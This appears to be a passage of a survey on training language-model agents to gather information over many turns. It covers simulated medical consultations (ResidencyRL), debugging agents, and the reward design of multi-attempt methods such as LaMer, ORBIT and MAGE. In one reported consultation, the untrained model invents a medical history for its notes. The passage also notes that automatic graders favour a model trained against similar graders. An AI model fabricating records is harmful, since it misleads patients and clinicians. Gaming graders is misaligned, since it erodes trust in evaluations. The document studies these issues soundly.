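Medical consultations allow much longer questioning. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with GRPO on simulated online consultations. Each consultation allows up to 60 dialogue turns and eight further actions, such as submitting a diagnosis. Another copy of Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the patient, following one of about 57,000 generated cases.

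In one case, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips and says she takes a blood pressure pill. The pill is lisinopril, which she started two weeks earlier and which caused the swelling, but the simulator's instructions forbid naming it unless the doctor asks for the exact name or class. In a small set of adversarial cases, patients play down emergencies or press for unsafe treatment.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is given the true case and grades each consultation from −3 to 3. The management plan can earn up to 1 point, the diagnosis 0.67, and a thorough history 0.33. Communication, documentation and style make up the rest, and each safety failure subtracts up to 3 points. Consultations also lose 0.1 points at 30 turns, rising to 1 point at 40. Without this penalty, the model being trained asked about every possible symptom. Each turn after the 30th subtracts about 0.09 points, slightly more than a perfect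 score on social history adds (0.33/4 ≈ 0.08).

The researchers tested the model on 200 new adversarial cases, using the same grading system. A *red flag* is a warning sign of serious illness.

| Adversarial cases | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis (at least 4 out of 5) | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a red flag | 45.5% | 31.5% |
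| Judged the case less urgent than it was | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Missed red flags fell by 31% in relative terms, but the trained model still missed them in almost a third of these cases. On ordinary cases, the share of good diagnoses rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%.

Longer conversations don't fully explain the improvement. The researchers also tested the original model with five complete consultations in its prompt as examples, chosen from the highest-scoring ones produced during training. Its consultations then averaged 22.3 turns in ordinary cases, compared with 16.8 without the examples and 19.9 for the trained model. Its score for history-taking, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.40 to 0.52, but the trained model scored 0.62 in fewer turns. The examples did not improve the original model's diagnoses.

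CRAFT-MD, an outside benchmark, helps separate skill at questioning from medical skill. The model receives the complete case in one condition and has to question a simulated patient in the other.

| Condition and form of answer | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete case, free text | 81.3% | 84.5% | +3.2 |
| Questioning, free text | 58.1% | 62.8% | +4.7 |
| Complete case, multiple choice | 94.2% | 93.7% | −0.5 |
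| Questioning, multiple choice | 82.4% | 84.0% | +1.6 |

For free-text answers, most of the gain appears even when the model has no information to gather. That leaves about 1.5 points to attribute to better questioning, and about 2 points for multiple-choice answers. None of the changes is statistically significant on its own. On this benchmark, practice in making diagnoses may account for as much of the improvement as practice in asking questions.

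Results also improved on AgentClinic, another unseen benchmark, but these gains are uncertain too. Accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on cases based on exam questions (p = 0.18), and from 53.5% to 60.0% on cases based on hospital records (p = 0.08). In the hospital cases, conversations grew from 11.2 to 15.8 turns, so the gain could come from better questions, a later diagnosis, or both.

Physicians' ratings were stronger evidence that questioning had improved. Physicians compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which model was which. They preferred the trained model's information gathering in 90.7% of pairs and its diagnostic assessment in 66.0%. In one case, a man had twice briefly lost his ability to speak, a possible sign of an impending stroke. The original model sent him to emergency care after five turns, then invented a medical history for its notes. The trained model also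 sent him to emergency care, but it took about ten turns and found out that he had diabetes and that his father had died of a stroke.

The automatic grades are somewhat too favourable to the trained model. On the same 97 cases, they usually ranked it higher even when the physicians did not, perhaps because it had been trained to score well with similar graders.

Liévin and colleagues also list limits of the training. All the patients were English speakers in the United States, the consultations used only text, and the model never received the results of tests it ordered. Every training case ended after one visit, so the reward gave no credit for a question that would help only at the next visit. The trained model outperformed the original on 120 cases with three visits each, but it already led by 89.3% to 85.0% at the first visit, so the result is not evidence that it had learned to prepare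 for later visits.

### Finding faults in code

In debugging, the program supplies the replies, and they are exact. But several studies of interactive debugging only prompt models, without training them. *debug-gym* (2025) gave agents a Python debugger, which pauses a running program to let the user inspect its variables. Even the strongest models were far from proficient with it, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of training data that records debugging step by step.

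Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, also tested prompted agents. In early runs, agents with a debugger kept editing code without inspecting the program's state, so the researchers locked the editing tool until the agent had used the debugger once. On 500 real bugs, GPT-OSS-120B repaired 40.3% with the debugger and 56.7% with an ordinary command line. The models may have had more practice with command lines. Magnuson and colleagues cite another 2026 study, *SWE-PDB*, in which training improved the use of debugging tools and the repair rate.

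Reinforcement learning for software repair often rewards only the final result, so an agent gets no separate credit for finding the faulty file or reproducing the failure. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) gives the example of DeepSWE, which is rewarded only for verified completion of the task. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extended reinforcement learning to a 72-billion-parameter agent that works interactively over many turns.

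*SWE-Ladder* (2026) adds guidance for those steps. The model being trained does the debugging, while a frozen teacher model with access to part of the answer assesses the text it writes. The teacher receives the files and lines that the correct repair changed for steps that search for the fault, the relevant tests for steps that reproduce the failure, and the repair itself only for steps that write the repair.

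On the same 500 bugs, this raised the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 9.6% to 16.4%. Training using GRPO with only the final reward reached 10.4%, and training with a teacher that saw the whole repair at every step reached 12.4%. That teacher may have helped less because a teacher given the repair assigns little value to looking for the fault, much as an expert who knows the secret word has no need to ask questions.

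Researchers disagree about whether a failed attempt should be rewarded for the information it produces. In *MURPHY* (2025), a model writes a program, sees how it fails and tries again. If a later version works, part of its reward goes to the failed attempt that produced the useful error message. The method raised first-try success by up to 6 percentage points over the strongest earlier methods that used such feedback.

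Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, argue that this backward credit is unnecessary because a model can write the correct program in one step from any earlier attempt, however bad. Each program can then be scored on its own correctness alone. Their method, µCode, also outperformed earlier methods. The one-step assumption is reasonable for a short problem whose description gives the model everything it needs, as in PAPRIKA's cellular automata. It is less plausible for a large repository, where the model can't write the repair until it has opened the right file.

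### Improving one solution for hours

In *AREX-2*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep improving a solution over many rounds of work, submission and feedback. They built the new training tasks from machine-learning code and programming problems. A scoring program takes the place of a user and returns a score and details such as error logs for each submission.

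AREX-2 learns by imitating a teacher agent, without reinforcement learning. The teacher works on each task for hours, often making hundreds of tool calls. It knows its budget in advance, so it can use early rounds to take measurements and later ones to act on them. The researchers keep runs that follow the rules and end with a high score, even if some rounds failed. AREX-2 learns to imitate only the steps that made progress, but the failures stay in the context so that it learns how to recover from them.

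This selection penalizes slow starts less than PAPRIKA's, which favors the fastest win. But a poor early submission loses AREX-2 little except time, because its score at any point is the best score it has reached so far.

On 188 open-ended programming problems, AREX-2 scored 54.4 after one hour, 65.9 after two and 70.7 after five. It did not have the highest score at first, but it overtook two DeepSeek models that stopped improving at 44.7 and 39.1. This pattern could come from a model that measures first or from one that is slow to write its first solution.

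The researchers compared the original Qwen model with AREX-2 on a set of machine-learning competitions. "Skills" here are short documents of advice in the model's context.

| Model | Skills | Rounds | Competitions with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | standard | 28.8% |
| Original | general | standard | 41.2% |
| Original | general and task-specific | more | 68.2% |
| AREX-2 | general and task-specific | standard | 75.8% |
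| AREX-2 | general and task-specific | more | 81.8% |

Training added 13.6 points when skills and rounds were equal, while advice and extra rounds added 39.4 points without any training. AREX-2 had trained on machine-learning tasks, so some of its advantage here may come from practice in the subject.

The test on research questions is meant to rule that out, because none of the new training runs involved research. On BrowseComp, where models have to find obscure facts online, AREX-2's accuracy rose from 64.8% with an average of 47 turns to 84.0% with 143. It received no feedback on whether its answers were right. Its 122-billion-parameter predecessor, trained on the same research data, scored more than 12 points lower with a similar number of turns. The researchers attribute the difference to the new training runs, but the predecessor also had a different underlying model. Training AREX-2's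 27-billion-parameter underlying model on the old research data alone would give a fairer comparison.

Written advice can also be very effective when the model has to run experiments. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) gave frozen models simulated physics puzzles and tools for testing ideas. After each batch of attempts, a second model turned the results into notes for later attempts. For a catapult puzzle, one note was to start with a low drop height and then repeatedly halve the range. On the two hardest levels, where models almost always failed without such help, GPT-6 Astra reached success rates of 100% and 76% through in-context adaptation alone.

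### What simulated people can hide

A simulated user or patient usually knows the hidden facts perfectly and reveals them under fixed rules. In the lisinopril case, asking for the drug's exact name always gets the correct answer, but a real patient may not remember the name or may give the wrong one.

Simulated people also tend to be too agreeable. Counsellors who practised with the simulated patients in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) wanted them to show more resistance and ambivalence. ResidencyRL's adversarial patients partly address this, but they made up only 2% of the training mix. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more positive feedback throughout, and using a more capable model did not reliably make them more realistic.

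A simulation can be accurate on average but wrong in ways that matter for diagnosis. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real respondents who had the same total scores on questionnaires. The two groups answered individual questions differently, which the distribution of total scores did not reveal. A model trained on such simulated patients could learn the wrong associations between symptoms.

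The choice of simulator can also change the measured result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. That is larger than the 7-point gain in ResidencyRL's adversarial diagnoses. Compared with tests with real people, the simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

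Results were more stable in *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025), a study of referring patients to the right hospital department, where models behaved similarly whether GPT-4o or DeepSeek played the patient. Three physicians also played patients, and GPT-4o's conversations resembled theirs most closely. But two simulators can share the same faults, and physicians know which symptoms are worth mentioning, while real patients often don't.

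## Objectives that span repeated attempts at one task

ResidencyRL did not reward questions that would help only at the next visit. To reward them, training has to include the next attempt and pass part of that attempt's reward back to the earlier one.

Three frameworks train a model over repeated attempts at one task. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LaMer, Lin and colleagues built ORBIT, and *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to games against opponents. In all three, the model attempts the task up to three times in a row with its earlier attempts in context. These are forms of *meta-reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the weights over many tasks so that the model gets better at learning in context within each one.

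| | LaMer | ORBIT | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per trial | up to 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After a success | the trial ends | the next attempt starts | no stated rule |
| Kept in context | past play and written reflections | past play | past play and written reflections |
| Reward | 10 for a success | number of successes | change in score since the last attempt |
| Cross-episode discount | 0.6 | none | 0.6 |

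These differences determine how much a model can afford to lose in its first attempt.

### Running a trial in LaMer

Jiang and colleagues mainly train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in four environments. In Sokoban, it pushes two boxes onto targets on a fully visible 6×6 board. In Minesweeper, it has to open every safe cell on a 6×6 board with three hidden mines. In WebShop, it buys a product that fits a description, such as slip-resistant men's loafers in a certain colour and size for under 70 dollars. In ALFWorld, it does household chores described in text, such as putting a mug on a desk.

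A trial has the following steps:

1. The model plays until it succeeds, fails or runs out of turns.
2. If it succeeds, the trial ends.
3. If it fails, a new prompt shows it the record of the attempt and asks it to identify its mistakes and write a better plan.
4. The model starts again from the same initial state, with the record and its own reflection in the context.
5. The trial ends after the third attempt, whatever the result.

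Each LaMer update uses eight trials per task, with up to three episodes per trial. The single-episode training used for comparison plays 24 separate episodes, which Jiang and colleagues describe as the same number of trajectories. But LaMer can play fewer than 24, because a trial ends at the first success. A model that won half its episodes would average 1.75 per trial, or 14 in total. LaMer still took about twice as long to train, because the episodes in a trial must run one after another, while separate episodes can run at the same time.

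### How a later win counts towards earlier moves

LaMer gives each move a *return*, the total reward that training counts in its favour. For a move in episode n,

return = (reward still to come in episode n) + Σ γ^(m − n) × (reward in episode m),

where the sum covers the later episodes m of the trial and γ is the cross-episode discount. A second discount reduces the reward for wins that take more turns within an episode, but the calculations below leave it out.

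Suppose the model loses two episodes and then wins the third, earning 10 points. The moves in the third episode have a return of 10, those in the second 0.6 × 10 = 6, and those in the first 0.6² × 10 = 3.6. Single-episode training would give the moves in both lost episodes a return of 0.

A positive return doesn't guarantee that training makes a move more likely, because the update depends on how the return compares with those of other trials at the same task. Suppose that four of the eight trials succeed at the first attempt, two at the second and one at the third, while the last trial never succeeds. The mean return for first-episode moves is

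(4 × 10 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 3.6 + 0) / 8 = 6.95.

The table shows how far each trial's first episode is above or below the mean, compared with single-episode training on the same eight first episodes.

| Trial | LaMer | Single-episode training |
|---|---|---|
| Won at the first attempt | +3.05 | +5 |
| Won at the second | −0.95 | −5 |
| Won at the third | −3.35 | −5 |
| Never won | −6.95 | −5 |

So LaMer still discourages the moves in a first attempt that failed before a second-attempt win, but only slightly. It discourages a failure that led nowhere much more strongly. (By default, LaMer uses GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares moves made from the same state, which this example ignores.)

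With γ = 0, each move would get credit only for reward from its own episode. This would still differ from ordinary single-episode training, because the second and third attempts would include the earlier ones in their context. The model could learn to use a record of past failures without getting any reward for making that record more informative. An improvement across attempts therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned to explore in the first one.

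### When a weaker first attempt pays

Let a success be worth 1, and let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the chances of success at each attempt, given that the earlier ones failed. The expected value of a LaMer trial is then

V = p₁ + γ(1 − p₁)p₂ + γ²(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)p₃.

The table applies this to three policies. Policy A has a 50% chance of success on every attempt. Policy B gathers more information in its first attempt, which lowers its chance of success on that attempt to 40% but raises it to 70% on each attempt after a failure. Policy C uses its first attempt only to explore, so that attempt always fails, and it then has an 80% chance on each later attempt.

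| Cross-episode discount | Policy A (50%, 50%, 50%) | Policy B (40%, 70%, 70%) | Policy C (0%, 80%, 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.695 | 0.697 | 0.538 |
| 0.9 | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.850 |

Policies A and B score equally at a discount factor of about 0.59. At LaMer's default of 0.6, the objective therefore scores them almost equally, even though B gives up 10 percentage points once and gains 20 on each later attempt. At 0.9, B scores clearly higher.

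In LaMer, the model never gains by deliberately losing a game it is certain to win, because a trial contains at most one success, which is worth 1 if it comes now and at most γ if it comes later. But giving up an uncertain chance of winning can help. When γ is 0.9, policy C beats policy A even though it always fails its first attempt. When γ is 0.6, a policy that always fails its first attempt is worth at most 0.6, so it can beat a policy with the same chance of winning at every attempt only if that chance is below about 40%.

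Sacrificing the current game is much easier to justify when the chance of winning it is tiny. In the earlier twenty-questions example, the player had 64 candidate words and one turn left, with a second game to follow. Guessing is worth 1/64 + γ × 1/4, and asking another question is worth γ × 1/2. At a discount of 0.6, guessing is worth 0.17 and asking is worth 0.30, so the objective favours the question even though asking it means certainly losing the first game. The question is better at any discount above 0.0625.

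Jiang and colleagues illustrate exploration with a navigation task in which, they say, the best strategy is to locate the target in the first episode and reach it as efficiently as possible in the second. But under their stopping rule, a trial ends with the full reward once the model reaches the target, so a model that finds the target should go to it immediately if it can. Waiting for the second episode makes sense only when too few turns remain to reach the target in the first.

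Jiang and colleagues also trained models with different discounts. They got the best final results at about 0.6 in Sokoban and WebShop, and at about 0.9 in Minesweeper. They measured the share of tasks solved within three attempts, which is V with γ = 1. If training found the best policy for each objective, no discount below 1 could do better on this measure. The advantage of 0.6 in two environments must therefore come from how training works in practice. One possible reason is that the result of a third attempt depends on many later moves, so it is a noisy signal of whether a first-attempt move was good.

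### Writing reflections as a trained step

Between attempts, LaMer prompts the model to reason through what went wrong, then write a concise plan that names specific moves it should have made. This reflection goes into the context of the next attempt. If that attempt succeeds, training makes the reflection more likely, just as it does with a good move.

The paper's main text bases the reward for a reflection on the reward in the next episode, while the appendix refers to the reward in the *subsequent episodes*. The difference matters if, after a first failure, a reflection recommends using the second attempt to gather information before trying to win the third. If only the next episode counted, that reflection would earn nothing even if the information helped the model win the third attempt. The prompt also encourages the model to correct its mistakes but doesn't mention that it could plan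 another attempt just to gather information.

Jiang and colleagues compared three kinds of memory, using the success rate within three attempts:

| Kept in context | Sokoban | Minesweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past play only | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| Reflections only | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| Both | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

Keeping the reflections without the record of play worked best in all three environments, though its lead over keeping both was negligible in Sokoban. The researchers suggest that reflections give more concise guidance. This fits the search experiments by JafariRaviz and colleagues, where replacing the full record with summaries also helped. The comparison shows that reflections are useful, but measuring how much of the benefit comes from training the model to write them would require a version with untrained reflections.

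A trained reflection can also contain poor reasoning. In a published Minesweeper example, the reflection recommends opening a cell because it isn't adjacent to any revealed cell, then describes the same cell as adjacent to a revealed 2. Since the reward depends on the outcome of the next attempt, bad advice can be rewarded if the model doesn't follow it or succeeds by luck.

MAGE also uses written reflections, with similar prompts. Its published loss includes only the moves in the games, and Yang and colleagues don't state whether they also train on the reflections. The same weights produce both, so training on the moves alone could still change the reflections.

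### Counting successes in ORBIT

ORBIT always gives the model three attempts, even if it succeeds before the last one. The reward is the number of successes, from 0 to 3. Lin and colleagues also express this goal as minimising regret relative to a player who already knows the task's hidden facts. That player's expected score doesn't depend on what the model does, so minimising regret means maximising the expected number of successes.

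LaMer calculates returns separately for each move, but ORBIT gives every move in a trial the same advantage. It plays four trials of each task and subtracts their mean number of successes. Suppose the results are as follows, where W is a win and L is a loss:

| Trial | Successes | Advantage of every move |
|---|---|---|
| L, W, W | 2 | +1 |
| W, L, L | 1 | 0 |
| L, L, W | 1 | 0 |
| L, L, L | 0 | −1 |

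Training makes the moves in the first trial's lost opening game more likely because two wins followed. It doesn't change the likelihood of the moves in the second trial's winning opening game. Crediting the lost game for later wins rewards useful exploration, but also any careless moves in that game. Playing many trials averages out such errors.

If the chance of success doesn't depend on whether earlier attempts succeeded, policy A averages 1.5 successes, policy B 1.8 and policy C 1.6. Policy C beats policy A, so in ORBIT, using the first attempt only to explore can raise the average number of successes even when the model gives up a 50% chance of winning that attempt.

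However, in many of ORBIT's games, the model can repeat a win. If it finds the secret word in Wordle, it can enter the same word in the next two attempts. A model that first wins at attempt one, two or three and repeats the win in every remaining attempt earns a total of 3, 2 or 1, which is 1, 0.67 or 0.33 of the maximum. LaMer's values for the same results are 1, 0.6 and 0.36, so the two objectives are almost the same when wins can be repeated.

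This reverses the comparison between policies A and C. If any win can be repeated, A earns

3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.125 = 2.13 successes.

Policy B earns 2.17 and policy C earns 1.76. Even a policy that failed the first attempt and then always won would earn only 2. ORBIT has no explicit discount, but losing the chance to repeat an early win has the same effect.

Rock-paper-scissors is different because the opponent chooses at random, with fixed hidden tendencies, so repeating the moves from a won game doesn't guarantee another win. But deliberately losing wouldn't help much either, since players normally see the opponent's choice whether they win or lose.

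ORBIT's simplified Blackjack may offer a better opportunity to sacrifice one attempt to improve the next. If the face-down deck keeps the same order between attempts, a player with a weak hand could draw cards to see what they are, go over 21, and choose better cards in the next attempt. The player would give up whatever chance they had of winning by standing on the original hand.

### ORBIT's prompt and step budget

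ORBIT's instructions to the model don't quite match its reward. ORBIT tells the model that it has several episodes with "a fixed total step budget" and should use earlier information to "succeed faster". A shared budget could change the best strategy considerably. In Mastermind, for example, a player with nine guesses to divide among three games might give up early on the first to save guesses for the others.

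The published procedure doesn't allow this. Each attempt has its own limit, such as three guesses in Mastermind, and unused guesses don't carry over. The nine guesses are the most that the three attempts can use in total. Any win within the limit also earns the same reward, regardless of speed. So neither the prompt nor the step budget removes the possible benefit of throwing away the first attempt.

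A limit on context length could do so. All three attempts, including the model's reasoning, have to fit within about 32,000 tokens. If a trial runs over, Lin and colleagues cut it off and give it a reward of zero, even if the model had already won a game. If policy C's longer exploration led to such overruns, an additional 6.25% risk of running over would be enough to cancel its advantage of 1.6 successes to policy A's 1.5.

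### Rewarding improvement in MAGE

Yang and colleagues train Qwen3-4B on three single-player environments (ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban) and two games against opponents, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a simple form of poker with three cards. Each two-player trial consists of three games against the same opponent. The opponent's type, such as a cautious or an aggressive poker player, is hidden from the model. In its first game of tic-tac-toe, the model might leave a line open to test whether the opponent takes advantage, then use the result in the next two games.

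Training compares each trial only with other trials against the same opponent. Otherwise, a weak opponent would make the model's moves look better than they were. Mixing opponents within comparison groups lowered the final tic-tac-toe success rate from 67.2% to 54.7%.

The main change from LaMer is the reward. Let S₁, S₂ and S₃ be the scores in the three attempts, where a success scores 10, a failure −10, and an unclear result 0. Small penalties for invalid moves and overlong replies come on top. The rewards for the three episodes are

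S₁, S₂ − S₁ and S₃ − S₂.

The objective that Yang and colleagues state is to maximise the expected sum of these rewards. The first two scores cancel:

S₁ + (S₂ − S₁) + (S₃ − S₂) = S₃.

Under this objective, only the final attempt matters. The model could lose the first two games without penalty if doing so even slightly improved its chance in the third. Yang and colleagues write that the policy therefore has no incentive to maximise reward in the first two episodes.

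But the returns used in training include the cross-episode discount of 0.6, which prevents the scores from cancelling completely. With LaMer's kind of discounting, the return for moves in the first episode is

S₁ + 0.6 × (S₂ − S₁) + 0.36 × (S₃ − S₂) = 0.4 S₁ + 0.24 S₂ + 0.36 S₃.

The first score now has more weight than either of the others. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, policies A, B and C score 0.50, 0.58 and 0.48 under the discounted version, and 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80 under the stated objective. Policy C, which throws away its first attempt, therefore ranks first under the stated objective and last under the discounted version. The discounted version would rank policy C first only at a discount above 0.8, and the first score would lose all its weight only at a discount of 1.

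### Two readings of the published formula

The formula that Yang and colleagues give for the return makes this less certain. For each later episode, LaMer's formula adds the reward earned within that episode. MAGE's formula, read literally, adds that episode's whole return, which already includes a share of the reward from the episodes after it. The reward for the third episode therefore counts twice, once directly and once through the second:

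S₁ + 0.6 × [(S₂ − S₁) + 0.6 × (S₃ − S₂)] + 0.36 × (S₃ − S₂) = 0.4 S₁ − 0.12 S₂ + 0.72 S₃.

Now the second score has a negative weight. If two first attempts had the same score and led to the same third score, training would favour the one followed by a worse second attempt. The negative weight applies only to moves in the first attempt. For moves in the second, both formulas give the second score a weight of 0.4 and the third a weight of 0.6.

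The table compares the return for first-episode moves under the two readings with the sum in the stated objective. Each win scores 10 and each loss scores −10.

| Results | Stated objective | Plain discounting | Literal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, W, W | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| L, W, W | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| L, L, W | 10 | −2.8 | 4.4 |
| W, L, L | −10 | −2 | −2 |
| L, L, L | −10 | −10 | −10 |

With plain discounting, winning only the first game scores slightly higher than winning only the last. Under the literal formula, winning only the last game scores much higher than winning only the first, and even higher than winning the last two.

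The appendix gives the discount and the scores but not how the program adds up the returns, so it doesn't settle which version the training used. Some evidence suggests that the literal formula is a slip in notation. Yang and colleagues write that LaMer inspired their formula, and that their code builds on LaMer's. The term also refers to step 0 of a later episode, as in LaMer, although MAGE numbers its steps from 1. Plain discounting is therefore more likely, though not certain. In both versions, the first score has a weight of 0.4, so the model has an incentive to win its first attempt.

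### What the change-in-score reward can alter

Yang and colleagues compared their change-in-score reward with a version that used each attempt's score directly and kept the cross-episode discount. Their reward gave better final results, possibly because it shifted weight towards the last attempt. Using the scores directly gives the three attempts weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.36, so the third has about 18% of the total. The change-in-score reward gives it 36% under plain discounting and 72% under the literal formula.

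They also tested a version that credited each attempt only with its own reward. The model still improved over successive attempts, but its final success rates were lower. This suggests that a model can learn to use earlier attempts without being rewarded for exploring in them, and that passing reward back from later attempts to earlier ones helps further.

Rewarding improvement has a side effect in the last episode. A model that loses the second game and wins the third gets a reward of 20 for its third-game moves, while a model that wins both gets 0. In a group with equal numbers of these two cases, the average is 10, so training would reinforce winning third-game moves after a loss and discourage them after a win. These effects make individual updates noisier, but they largely cancel over many trials because third-game moves can't change the second game's score.

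### Whether the model knows that another attempt will follow

An early loss is useful only if a later attempt follows. ORBIT's instructions state from the start that the model will face the same task several times. A model could therefore learn to explore more when its instructions mention another attempt and to play for an immediate win when they don't. But ORBIT's training instructions always mention further attempts, so the model gets no practice in telling the two situations apart.

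LaMer's prompt for the first attempt doesn't mention a second. It describes the game and asks for a move, and the section that holds past experience in later attempts is empty. The same prompt could be used for a single game. If the model learned to accept a lower chance of success on the first attempt to help later ones, it couldn't tell from this prompt whether there would be any later attempts.

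MAGE's game prompts don't give a fixed number of attempts either. The Kuhn poker prompt instructs the model to maximise its total chips "over the long run", which is a different goal from winning the last game. A model following that instruction would count chips lost in the first game against its total, while the stated training objective would give them no weight.

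## What the trained models do on first and later attempts

If trial-based training teaches a model to sacrifice early attempts for information, the model should succeed less often on first attempts, and more often on later ones, than a model trained on single episodes. Some but not all of the published results for LaMer, ORBIT and MAGE show this pattern, which can also arise without any sacrifice.

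### LaMer attempt by attempt

Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with several single-episode training methods, of which GiGPO did best. The table shows the share of tasks each trained model solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Starting model and environment | Training | One attempt | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
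| Qwen3-4B, Minesweeper | GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Sokoban | GiGPO | 5.9% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| | LaMer | 17.6% | 19.9% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Minesweeper | GiGPO | 39.1% | 41.4% | 42.2% |
| | LaMer | 47.7% | 61.3% | 65.6% |

With Qwen, LaMer leads within three attempts by 12 points in Sokoban, 19 in Minesweeper and 14 in WebShop. The paper's abstract appears to swap the last two figures. On the first attempt, LaMer trails by 8 points in Minesweeper and 6 in WebShop. Jiang and colleagues take the weaker start and quick recovery as a sign that the model has learned to explore in its early episodes.

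The Llama results don't fit that reading well. If the training taught models to sacrifice the first attempt at Minesweeper, both starting models should show some loss, but with Llama, LaMer's first-attempt success rate was 9 points higher than GiGPO's. This comparison isn't decisive either, because GiGPO may have worked badly on Llama, as its 5.9% in Sokoban suggests.

Training could have taught the LaMer model to trade early success for later success. With LaMer's discount of 0.6, its Qwen results in Minesweeper score 0.60 per trial and GiGPO's score 0.54, so the training objective favours LaMer's weaker start and stronger finish.

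### When the comparison model can see its failures

The GiGPO models in this table began every attempt with no record of the previous ones, while the LaMer models had the record and their own reflections, so part of LaMer's lead could come from having a memory. Jiang and colleagues checked this in an appendix by giving the GiGPO-trained Qwen model the same kind of memory. Its success within three attempts rose to 47.9% in Sokoban and 60.4% in Minesweeper, and fell to 74.0% in WebShop. LaMer still led by 8 points in Sokoban, 14 in Minesweeper and 15 in WebShop.

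Totals like these combine success on the first attempt with recovery from a failed one. *Learning to Correct* (2026), a study of training over several attempts at reasoning problems, instead reports success on each attempt among problems where all earlier attempts failed. A similar figure for LaMer is the share of first-attempt failures that the model recovered from by its third attempt. The calculation assumes that memory doesn't affect GiGPO's first attempts, since the memory is still empty then.

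| Qwen3-4B | Sokoban | Minesweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO without memory | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| GiGPO with memory | 11% | 18% | 2% |
| LaMer | 23% | 54% | 66% |

LaMer's models recover from failure far more often than the GiGPO model, even when both are given a memory of what went wrong. But the GiGPO model was not trained with such a memory. A closer comparison would train a model on the same trials as LaMer's but reward each attempt only for its own result. Yang and colleagues trained one version of MAGE this way, and it still improved over successive attempts.

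Yang and colleagues also trained their own LaMer and GiGPO models from Qwen3-4B, and their results partly contradict those of Jiang and colleagues. Their LaMer model finished behind GiGPO in Sokoban (68.8% against 71.9%) and WebShop (70.3% against 79.7%), and slightly ahead in household chores (89.8% against 88.3%). When they put a LaMer-style reward into their own framework, success in WebShop rose by only about 0.8 points over the attempts, compared with 21 points in the original LaMer results. Among other differences in set-up, Yang and colleagues let the model reason at length before acting, while Jiang and colleagues turned that mode off. Neither paper isolates the cause of the discrepancy, but the size of LaMer's gains on later attempts may depend heavily on such details.

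### ORBIT on games it never practised

A model's success rate within three attempts is always at least as high as its rate on the first attempt, even if it learns nothing between attempts. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting each attempt separately, which they can do because an ORBIT trial continues after a win. They trained Qwen3-8B on five games and tested it on two others. Their comparison model was trained on the same five games with single-episode rewards. During testing, earlier attempts stayed in context.

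| Success on the third attempt | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 27% |
| Single-episode training | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

Single-episode training achieved 23 points of ORBIT's 33-point gain in Maze, but none of its gain in Mastermind. ORBIT's success rose with each attempt in both games, while the single-episode model's levelled off or declined. A decline is surprising because the model has more information on each attempt. One likely reason is that its training never included a context full of earlier games.

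These are the strongest transfer results among the three methods, because Maze and Mastermind have different rules from the training games. The trained models still leave much of the available information unused. In this version of Mastermind, perfect play wins the first game about 37% of the time (44 of the 120 codes) but can always win the third, because nine guesses are more than enough to find the code. ORBIT won its third game 59% of the time, although it could win again by re-entering a code it had already found.

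Lin and colleagues also counted how many new states (in a maze, new cells) each model visited after failing. On the second attempt, the untrained model visited an average of 1.64, the single-episode model 4.11 and ORBIT 4.69. On the third, after two failures, the averages were 0.94, 1.27 and 1.48. Single-episode training therefore accounts for about 80% of ORBIT's increase over the untrained model on the second attempt and 60% on the third. Small differences are hard to interpret because the models failed on different tasks.

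In a published maze example, ORBIT fails twice, recalls both routes and chooses a third that reaches the goal. Visiting new places after a failure is useful exploration, but it is different from giving up an early chance of reaching the goal to learn the map. Nothing in the example suggests that ORBIT did that in its first two attempts.

The results for the 14-billion-parameter ORBIT model come closer to suggesting that first-attempt success is sacrificed for later success. Larger models improved most on the third attempt and only modestly on the first, where success sometimes dropped at the largest size. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models may use early attempts more for gathering information.

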